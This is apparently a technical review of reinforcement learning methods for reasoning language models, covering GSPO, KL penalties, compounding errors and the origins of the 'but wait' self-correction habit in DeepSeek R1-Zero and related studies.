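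These results are more convincing than the theory behind them. The exact importance weight for a response is s^T, but GSPO uses its T-th root, s, which is not a correct importance weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test, on a model of the same type, in which GSPO's clipping was kept but the ratio was no longer used as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so GSPO's advantage probably comes from leaving out responses that have drifted too far.

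GSPO also gives every token in a response the same weight. *HISPO* (2026) points out that this ignores the different segments of a reasoning trace, so the update either includes or excludes the whole of a response that contains an error and its repair. This trade-off can be worthwhile for agents with long trajectories. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO in all its training stages because token ratios vary too much over many steps. Clipping can also be gradual, with larger ratios smoothly given less weight. In *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO lost entropy faster than either GSPO or a method of this kind.

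### From the reference to the sampler

The first RLHF system for language models automatically adjusted β by at most 2 per cent at a time to hold the divergence near a target. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, and many who train reasoning models removed the penalty. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course that they did this to speed up learning, and that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. A policy can write strange text that a reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas an answer checker gives it less to exploit.

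Even without the penalty, training limits how far the policy drifts. Lambert cites work showing that when many solutions earn a high reward, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the starting policy. In a run that applied GRPO directly to an OLMo 2 base model with no penalty (β = 0), the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

Developers of recent models trained to use tools have continued to leave out the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His team tested a small penalty in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

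Tool use has brought back controls that limit how far the model being trained drifts from the sampler, which generates the rollouts. Agent rollouts can run to more than 20 turns, and the weights may change while a rollout is still in progress. The generation and training software can also compute different probabilities from the same weights. In TMax, there was no instability below five turns, but instability increased past ten.

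Ordinary clipping protects poorly against such mismatches because it doesn't limit how high the ratio can go in a failed rollout. If the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.05, then ρ = 50, and an advantage of −0.58 becomes a weight of −29. Lambert describes three recent methods that remove tokens from the update when the gap is too large: IcePop in GLM-5, a range of allowed log-ratios in Kimi's recipe, and divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). DPPO measures the gap by the change in probability instead of the ratio. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 2 but a change of only 0.001, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a change of 0.3. DPPO should therefore let a rare correction grow more than clipping does.

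The case for dropping the reference penalty isn't settled. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty weight β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with rollouts generated by much older weights. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005, using either the k1 KL estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator as a loss. A policy held near a fixed reference stays fairly close to its own recent copies, so the penalty can indirectly limit drift from the weights that generated the rollouts.

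### Anchors that move

A fixed reference penalises every lasting change, including useful ones. Zhang and Ba replace it with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights θ:

θ_anchor ← ηθ_anchor + (1 − η)θ

The recommended setting is η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, so the starting weights still make up half of the anchor after about 690 steps. Once the anchor gives "wait" a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.5, the penalty for each "wait" is 0.22β instead of 2.3β. The penalty therefore mainly limits how fast the policy changes, and a habit that persists eventually incurs almost no penalty, whether or not it repairs errors.

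On six mathematics benchmarks, the moving anchor raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 50.3 with GRPO to 52.8. On seven question sets, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model using a search engine rose from 31.2 to 34.8. Estimating the divergence more accurately, by calculating it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and sampling from the rest, raised the search score further, to 42.3 with forward KL and 36.4 with reverse KL. Adding a term that moved probability towards less likely tokens raised the reverse KL score to 42.5, which suggests that keeping probability spread across more tokens accounts for much of the gain.

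### Charging a token for later drift

Choosing a token also changes the prefixes that follow, and so the divergence at later positions. Adding up separate token losses leaves this effect out, and Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient at best. Yao and colleagues derive the missing term. With reverse KL, each token's weight should be

A − β · (sum of the log-ratios from this token to the end)

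Suppose "wait" has a log-ratio of 2.3 and the log-ratios of the recheck that follows it add up to 6. With β = 0.01, the correction for "wait" is 0.01 × (2.3 + 6) = 0.083, which reduces an advantage of 1.73 to about 1.65.

Yao and colleagues' method, future-KL regularised policy optimisation (FRPO), makes this correction after GRPO has calculated its advantages. The order matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct and KL penalties reduce their rewards to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. GRPO turns these differences into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and would produce the same advantages if β were a hundred times smaller. When Yao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, training collapsed for all three models they tested. Shah and colleagues put k1 in the reward without this collapse, probably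 because their methods don't divide by the standard deviation.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | No penalty | KL as a loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
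| Qwen3-30B | MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |

FRPO led on all six benchmarks for the largest model, but its results were mixed for the smaller ones. The ordinary KL loss helped the 4B model a lot but slightly harmed the 30B model, so a finding about the penalty at one model size may not hold at another.

Zhang and Ba conclude instead that in long reasoning each token should be penalised only for its own divergence. Their main evidence is that WARP, an earlier method that penalises the divergence of whole responses, scored 10.6 on the search questions, compared with 31.2 for GRPO. But WARP differs from FRPO in two ways. It treats later tokens differently, and it includes the penalty in the reward, which may explain its poor score.

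Future-KL terms give tokens in the same rollout different weights without a critic, but the differences depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on whether a token is wrong. If the policy is as likely as the reference to write an incorrect sum, and then continues as the reference would, every log-ratio is zero and the incorrect sum keeps the same advantage as the correct sums around it.

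## Compounding errors and what a model learns from its own mistakes

A policy can stay close to its reference and still make mistakes, and each mistake remains in the prefix for the rest of the response. If later tokens can't correct these mistakes, long responses should almost always fail. How often they fail depends on whether errors lead to more errors and whether training teaches the model to recover.

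### The argument from (1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible responses as a tree, with the correct ones forming a small subtree. If each new token has a probability e of leaving that subtree, a response of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, this is 0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated in September 2025 that autoregressive language models are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

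Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the same formula a more hopeful reading in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They calculate that the success rate falls to 50 per cent after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore extends this length from about 69 steps to about 693.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no later token repairs them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked him whether the model might be drawn toward the truth, since the training data should represent it well. LeCun replied that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but training can't cover the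 enormous number of other possible prompts. His answer concerns unfamiliar prompts more than what a model does after an error.

Even if errors depend on each other, the chance of making none in n steps is the product of (1 − e_t) over those steps, where e_t is the chance of an error at step t if there have been none so far. This product shrinks exponentially with n if e_t stays above some fixed positive level.

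The argument depends much more on errors being permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the pessimistic case, makes this assumption explicit by requiring that extending a response never brings it closer to the correct one. That is reasonable if the whole output has to match a reference, but wrong if a checker grades only the final answer, because a response that corrects its mistake still earns the full reward.

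### A model in which errors can be repaired

Miranda's alternative has two states, on course and off course, with some chance of returning. Suppose 1 per cent of on-course steps go wrong and 10 per cent of off-course steps recover. In the long run, responses go off course as often as they recover, so 0.01 × P(on) = 0.10 × P(off), and P(on) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 91 per cent. After 100 steps, the probability has settled at this level. About 63 per cent of responses contain at least one error by then, but most of those are back on course.

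The level holds only if every error can be repaired. If one error in ten is permanent and the other rates stay the same, the chance of being on course is about 84 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The exponential decline returns at roughly a tenth of its original speed, because only the permanent errors cause it. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real success rates at different lengths but reports no data.

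### Replies and measurements

An early reply came from a commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, who argued that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. Another commenter accepted this but argued that if a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human writers by a fixed average amount, its text becomes exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer. This commenter was concerned that the model has to generalise to text unlike its training data. The drift also builds up in correct responses, so it doesn't imply that the answer is wrong.

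Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate on "key tokens", the 5 to 10 per cent of tokens that depend on distant context. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Concentrating the errors in key tokens doesn't help by itself. If 10 of 100 tokens are key and each fails 10 per cent of the time, the average error rate is again 1 per cent, and the chance of getting all 10 right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The formula avoids exponential decay only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than n, the total number of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they cite a constant share of about 9 per cent, which would make k grow in proportion to n. The paper combines other people's results and has no new experiment to test the assumption.

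Measurements also contradict LeCun's formula, but some show models doing worse than it predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks without tools. The models shifted letters along the alphabet, added long integers or multiplied strings of quantum operators. An answer counted only if every position was right. Exponential decay did not fit any of the 19 accuracy curves. Accuracy stayed high on short problems, then collapsed around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions.

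One formula that fits the curves is exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)), where N is the length and α is above 1. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, for example, accuracy is 49 per cent at N = 100 and almost zero at N = 200. With α = 1, which gives ordinary exponential decay, accuracy at the same lengths would be 90 and 82 per cent. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. They also compared problems of different lengths, and a longer problem might make every step harder even without earlier errors.

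Sinha and colleagues separated these two explanations. In each turn of their task, the model looked up a number for a given word and added it to a running total. They rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then tested whether the model's next addition was correct. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and found that larger models were no less prone to it.

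Models that reason before answering largely avoided self-conditioning. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and DeepSeek-R1 over 100, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without written reasoning. But the test for self-conditioning counts a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. A model could pass by adding accurately to a wrong total without ever correcting it, so the result shows that these models resist further errors, but not that they recover from earlier ones.

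Evidence from small models is harder to interpret. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that training on 8,000 long reasoning examples made most small models write longer answers to arithmetic problems and make more mistakes. It attributes the extra mistakes to compounding errors, but the training may also have made the models worse at each step.

### What imitation leaves out

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from learning to predict likely text. After a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. Expert text also gives a model few examples of how to repair its own mistakes. *Contra LeCun* gives the example of a model that analyses a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain this mistake, so they don't show how to continue after it.

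Researchers in robotics had already studied this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. One error can take it into situations its training never covered, where it may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one error didn't make others more likely.

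Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains the learner on expert demonstrations. It then runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds these answers to the dataset and trains again. After several rounds, the extra task loss is about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and u is the most task loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u might be 3, and the same numbers give an extra task loss of 0.3. If the error is irreversible, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

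Two later papers qualify this result. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can avoid it if training uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do. The paper's result for deterministic experts also requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, querying the expert has no general advantage.

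Imitation therefore doesn't have to fail on long outputs. But Foster and colleagues get their guarantee by making it rare for the learner to depart from the expert at all, which doesn't imply that the learner can recover when it does. A small model trained on a much larger one's reasoning may also be unable to match it closely enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Practice on the model's own text

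On-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train the model on prefixes it wrote itself, including those with mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a repair by sampling, and the only feedback is the final reward. In distillation, a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities at every position of the student's text. Zhao and colleagues show that training the student to match these probabilities with forward KL is a form of DAgger in which the teacher is the expert. With reverse KL, the training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward at each token, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

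Suppose that after 28 + 13 = 31 the teacher writes "wait" with probability 0.4 and the student with probability 0.01. If both losses are calculated over the full vocabulary, forward KL pushes the student's logit for "wait" up by 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39, and reverse KL pushes it up by about 0.04. Both do this even if the student didn't write "wait" in that rollout. An outcome reward provides evidence about "wait" only when the student writes it, which happens 1 per cent of the time.

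Distillation, like the reference penalty, encourages recovery only if the comparison model tends to recover. Generating new student text also takes compute, whereas a trainer can reuse a teacher's text and stored probabilities. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons at equal compute, training on teacher text reached 38 to 40 per cent on a mathematics benchmark much sooner than training on student text, although student text gave better results after equal numbers of steps.

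### Avoiding an error and recovering from one

A small example shows how strongly an outcome reward teaches each skill. A policy gets the first step right with probability a = 0.6 and then always succeeds. After an error, it writes "wait" with probability w = 0.2 and then succeeds half the time. If it doesn't write "wait", it always fails. Its average reward is

J = a + (1 − a) · w · 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64

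Avoiding the error raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 1, so J increases with a, the probability of avoiding the error, at a rate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The derivative of a with respect to its logit is a(1 − a) = 0.24, so the expected gradient on that logit is 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216.

For recovery, raising w helps only in the 40 per cent of rollouts with an error, and then only half the time, so J rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per unit of w. Multiplying this by the logit factor, w(1 − w) = 0.16, gives an expected gradient of 0.032 on the logit for writing "wait" after an error, about a seventh of the gradient for avoidance.

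| First-step accuracy | Gradient for avoiding the error | Gradient for "wait" after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.0008 |

The two gradients are nearly equal when the policy usually gets the first step wrong. As accuracy improves, there are fewer errors to practise on, and the gradient for recovery shrinks in proportion. The policy mostly learns not to make the mistake. If training follows these average gradients exactly and changes nothing else, the probability of "wait" after an error rises from 20 per cent to only 24 per cent by the time first-step accuracy reaches 90 per cent, and to about 29 per cent when accuracy reaches 99 per cent.

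Small samples make recovery harder to learn. At 60 per cent accuracy, 4 per cent of rollouts contain an error and a successful repair, so about 28 per cent of groups of eight include at least one such rollout. At 90 per cent accuracy, only about 8 per cent of groups do. If repairs never succeed, or the policy never writes "wait", the gradient for recovery is zero. An outcome reward can therefore teach recovery without error labels, but only weakly, and only from errors the policy already repairs some of the time.

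### Extra practice from failed rollouts

Starting some attempts after the error removes the factor (1 − a). In the example, the gradient for "wait" would then be 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 at any first-step accuracy. This is ten times its ordinary value when first-step accuracy is 90 per cent.

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea in correction-oriented policy optimisation (CIPO). After an ordinary round of rollouts, the trainer puts an earlier attempt into the prompt with the original question, samples eight new responses and scores them with the same checker. It computes advantages within each group of eight and adds the resulting objective to the GRPO loss. A failed attempt with a slip in its last line is easier to repair than one with a flawed plan, so the new responses' scores differ between failures that GRPO would penalise equally.

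Some of the attempts in the prompts are correct, and a policy that rewrites everything may introduce errors into them. CIPO penalises a wrong response to a correct attempt, and it replays more correct attempts when the policy starts to introduce such errors. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first column is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the other two are mathematics scores on CriticBench, which tests models on solutions they are given.

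| Training | Solving problems | Correcting solutions | Critiquing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| GRPO | 59.8 | 70.7 | 93.9 |
| CIPO | 64.4 | 75.4 | 94.0 |

Extra compute doesn't explain the improvement in problem solving, since GRPO with twice the batch size scored only 59.7. When Ren and colleagues replayed only attempts collected before training began, the score fell to 60.5, which is consistent with the argument for practising on the model's current mistakes. Removing the penalty for spoiling correct attempts lowered the score to 57.4, below plain GRPO, so practice at correction can evidently do harm if it doesn't also teach the model when not to change an answer.

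CIPO improved correction much more than critique, where it scored almost the same as GRPO. The model was already good at judging mathematical solutions, so its critique had little room to improve. In these tests, the prompt includes a complete attempt, and the model has to judge it or give a new answer. Stopping partway through a response without being asked is a different task, which CIPO's correction practice doesn't train directly.

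## Where the "but wait" habit comes from

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model often uses words such as "wait" and "alternatively" when it reconsiders earlier steps. The habit could come from outcome rewards or from imitating other models' reasoning, as with Olmo 3, or it could come from ordinary pretraining text.

### The "aha moment" of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a companion model, R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning (RL) without supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a score for formatting. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering but no advice on how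 to reason. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses became much longer.

The "aha moment" is a passage in which an intermediate checkpoint tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring. The published excerpt omits some of the text in between and stops before the answer, so it shows the model restarting its work but not finding a mistake.

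DeepSeek's researchers also counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "mistake", during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold, but longer responses would contain more of these words even if the model used them at the same rate per token. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

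The researchers interpret the spikes as a form of reflection that the model learned at a particular stage. However, at step 8,200 they had doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in response length and performance to this change. A higher limit lets more long rollouts finish and earn a reward, including those in which the model rechecks its work. The change may therefore explain part of the rise in "wait", though not the occasional uses before step 8,200.

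*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes the episode as "self-evolution" and says that reflection seemed to emerge organically. It also concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that RL can unlock it with hard questions and a reliable checker. This is compatible with the habit being present but rare before RL.

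The released R1 model had another source for the habit. Its developers first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated between RL and more supervised training. In one mathematics example they published from the training data, the text reaches a correct formula, continues "Wait, that seems too simplified", checks the steps and confirms the formula. A model that imitates this example learns to write "wait" after a correct step. Smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output can pick up the phrase without any RL of their own.

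### What base models already write

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. R1-Zero was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the study that criticised GRPO's division by length, also sampled from this base model and found that its output already contained self-reflection like the "aha moment".

The habit may come from the pretraining data in several ways. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add them deliberately. The paper also says that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a large amount of reasoning text, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions that RL could then reinforce.

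The habit may also come from human conversation. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an "aha moment" and searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining. They found many matches in discussion forums, where one user proposes a solution, another objects, and someone tries a different approach. A model trained to continue such threads could learn to write both sides of the exchange. The evidence is only suggestive, because forums make up much of OpenWebMath and would contain many matches for most conversational phrases.

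*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested pretraining checkpoints on reasoning that contained deliberate errors and found that some ability to correct them develops before any RL. Interpretability researchers have also found a direction in a base model's activations that can trigger backtracking in a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model.

### Higher accuracy without more reflection

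If outcome rewards reliably created the habit, RL on a base model should make reflective words more common as accuracy rises. Yeo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset, using a program to check the answers. At intervals, they measured how often the model's answers contained "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however".

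Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 77.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, and from 13.3 to 23.3 per cent on AIME 2024. The base model already wrote "recheck" at times, and training did not make it do so more often. The words "wait", "retry" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common either. An outcome reward can therefore produce large gains without more visible reflection.

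Response length was also a misleading sign that the model was learning to think for longer. It fell at first and then grew, but it never exceeded the base model's length, and the KL divergence from the base model fell while the responses were growing. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the model back towards its earlier, longer answers.

They offer two reasons why their run differed from DeepSeek's: a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen too many short solutions to similar problems. The 4,096-token context limit also left much less room for rechecking than R1-Zero had.

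The counting method could also have hidden a change. The researchers evaluated this model with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token. If training had raised the probability of "wait" at some position from 0.05 to 0.4 while another token remained at 0.6, "wait" would still never have appeared there. The flat counts show that reflection did not become the most likely continuation more often, but its probability may still have changed.

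In other runs, the same team changed how often a model switched approaches by changing the reward. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, and its reward for correctness also depended on length. When the researchers discounted this reward more steeply, so that tokens far from the end received less credit, the model wrote "alternatively" more often, abandoned approaches sooner and became less accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a token 500 places before the end receives only 0.7 per cent of the final reward, so training gives little credit to early steps that prove useful later. RL can evidently make a correction marker more common for reasons unrelated to better error detection.

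### What the starting model contributes

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

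When Llama was fine-tuned on examples of such behaviour before RL, it matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they contained the right reasoning patterns. This suggests that the examples helped by supplying behaviour that RL could reinforce, rather than by teaching correct solutions.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, because it is hard to control what a pretrained model has already learned from its training text. Some models learned from complete records of a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier states, and others learned from solutions without backtracking. With the same amount of compute, one long search with backtracking did worse than several independent attempts without it on Countdown, but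 better on Sudoku. After RL, the backtracking models improved substantially, while the others had limited and mixed gains. The search records had given the backtracking models a strategy that RL could improve, even on Countdown, where it was initially a disadvantage.

Adding reflection to training text is not always enough, though. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of long reasoning. They built one by prompting models for separate steps, including reflection and self-correction, and joining the steps. They took the other directly from QwQ-32B-Preview, which already wrote long reasoning.

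| Training text | MATH-500, before → after RL | TheoremQA, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled from separate steps | 48.2 → 52.4 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
| Written by QwQ | 54.1 → 59.4 | 21.8 → 25.2 |

Both models improved on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, but only the one trained on QwQ's text improved on TheoremQA. QwQ is also a different source of mathematical knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where its reflections occur.

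S²R, a method by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), first uses supervised training to teach a model to verify its answers and correct them when they fail. It then applies RL with rewards either for the whole outcome or for individual steps. With 3,100 examples of verification and correction, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent. Because the method teaches verification before RL, this result can't show that outcome rewards alone would have produced the behaviour.

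Supervised training can also teach a model to write "but wait" without teaching it to correct its mistakes. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues that varied the share of training examples in which reflection turned a wrong answer into a right one. Whether that share was 0 or 100 per cent, the trained models made such corrections only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time.

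SCoRe, an earlier method from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), addresses one likely cause. According to Zhao and colleagues, supervised correction data often contain other models' mistakes, so the learner doesn't practise correcting its own. SCoRe uses RL on two successive attempts by the same model. The first stage improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to the starting model's behaviour. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Without these measures, the model could earn most of the reward by improving its first attempt and repeating it as the second. SCoRe's results show that RL can teach correction when designers reward it directly, which is a stronger signal than R1-Zero received.

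### Proposing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

A model that corrects itself has to produce answers and also judge when to replace them. Zhao and colleagues split the policy into these two parts for analysis, although the same network performs both. After each proposed answer, the model either stops or tries again. Let p be the chance that a proposed answer is right, c the chance of stopping after a right answer, and w the chance of trying again after a wrong one. If these rates stay constant across attempts, the final accuracy is

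accuracy = p · c / [1 − p(1 − c) − (1 − p)w]

The numerator is the chance of stopping with a right answer on a given attempt, and the denominator is the chance of stopping at all. If p = 0.2, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the accuracy is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 per cent. If w = 0 instead, the model always keeps its first answer and its accuracy is 20 per cent.

To test the idea, the team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, one by SFT on text that included reflection and the other by RL. They then tested both on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 100 problems per cell.

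| Training | 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| SFT with reflection | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

Both models almost always kept correct answers. The RL model retried after 40 to 60 per cent of wrong ones even on the hardest problems, while the SFT model's retry rate fell towards zero as problems got harder. Zhao and colleagues conclude that RL improves the decision to keep an answer or retry more than it improves the proposed answers, and that this is the main reason the RL model does better on unfamiliar problems.

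Their formula supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. On the 3 × 7 problems, an RL model with w = 0.5 and c = 1 would need to get about 56 per cent of its proposals right to reach 72 per cent accuracy. Without retrying, it would still score 56 per cent. The SFT model scored 4 per cent with almost no retrying, and would score only about 8 per cent if it made the RL model's decisions. Better decisions therefore account for between 4 and 16 points of the 68-point gap, and better proposals account for most of the rest.

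The experiment also compares RL with SFT rather than one model before and after RL, so it can't show how much RL changed the decision. The researchers identified decisions by phrases such as "Let me recompute", so they would have missed a silent change of answer. Multiplication has clear candidate answers and exact checks, whereas a long proof may contain many partial revisions and no complete answer until the end.

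The theoretical explanation is less persuasive than the measurements. Zhao and colleagues point out that a final reward gives proposals and decisions equal credit, while the KL penalty adds up over the hundreds of tokens in a proposal but only one token in a decision. They argue that the penalty therefore restrains proposals much more than decisions. But a decision to try again also leads to hundreds of further tokens, so a penalty that counts later drift penalizes the decision for the drift in those tokens too. The argument also can't explain a difference between proposals and decisions in training without a KL penalty, such as Olmo 3's.

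### Creating, amplifying or redirecting the habit

RL can reinforce a very rare phrase, as long as it appears in the rollouts. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts (512 per step for 10,400 steps). If the base model had written "wait" in just one rollout in 10,000, the run would have contained more than 500 examples even if the word had never become more frequent. A word can therefore be missing from a small sample of the base model's answers and still appear often enough in training for RL to reinforce it. The most plausible account of R1-Zero is that RL amplified an existing behaviour, especially since DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote similar passages.

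Amplification doesn't happen in every run, as the results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B show. But even if the number of reflective words stays constant, training could change when the model uses them. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's steps are wrong and it writes "wait" after 10 per cent of right and wrong steps alike. After training, it might write "wait" after 60 per cent of wrong steps and 7.4 per cent of right ones. The overall rate would still be about 10 per cent, but "wait" would now be about eight times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one.

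The third account, that RL redirects the habit towards errors, fits the averaging argument for outcome rewards, because rechecking helps only when there is an error to fix. The multiplication experiment offers some support, since the RL model retried after many wrong answers and few right ones. But its starting model may already have retried somewhat more often after wrong answers. Measuring c and w in the same model before and after RL, on problems where its proposals are equally accurate both times, would show whether training improved the decision to retry or only made reflection more frequent.

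## Whether spontaneous "wait" repairs mistakes

When a model writes "wait" and rechecks a result, it can correct a wrong result, replace a right one with a wrong one, confirm a right one, or keep a wrong one. Only the first repairs a mistake, and a model could write "wait" hundreds of times while leaving almost every result unchanged.

Counting the markers or correlating them with accuracy doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one 1,000 times each. Its initial result is right in 90 per cent of attempts at the easy problem and 20 per cent at the hard one. It writes "wait" much more often on the hard problem, but on either problem it does so equally often after right and wrong results.

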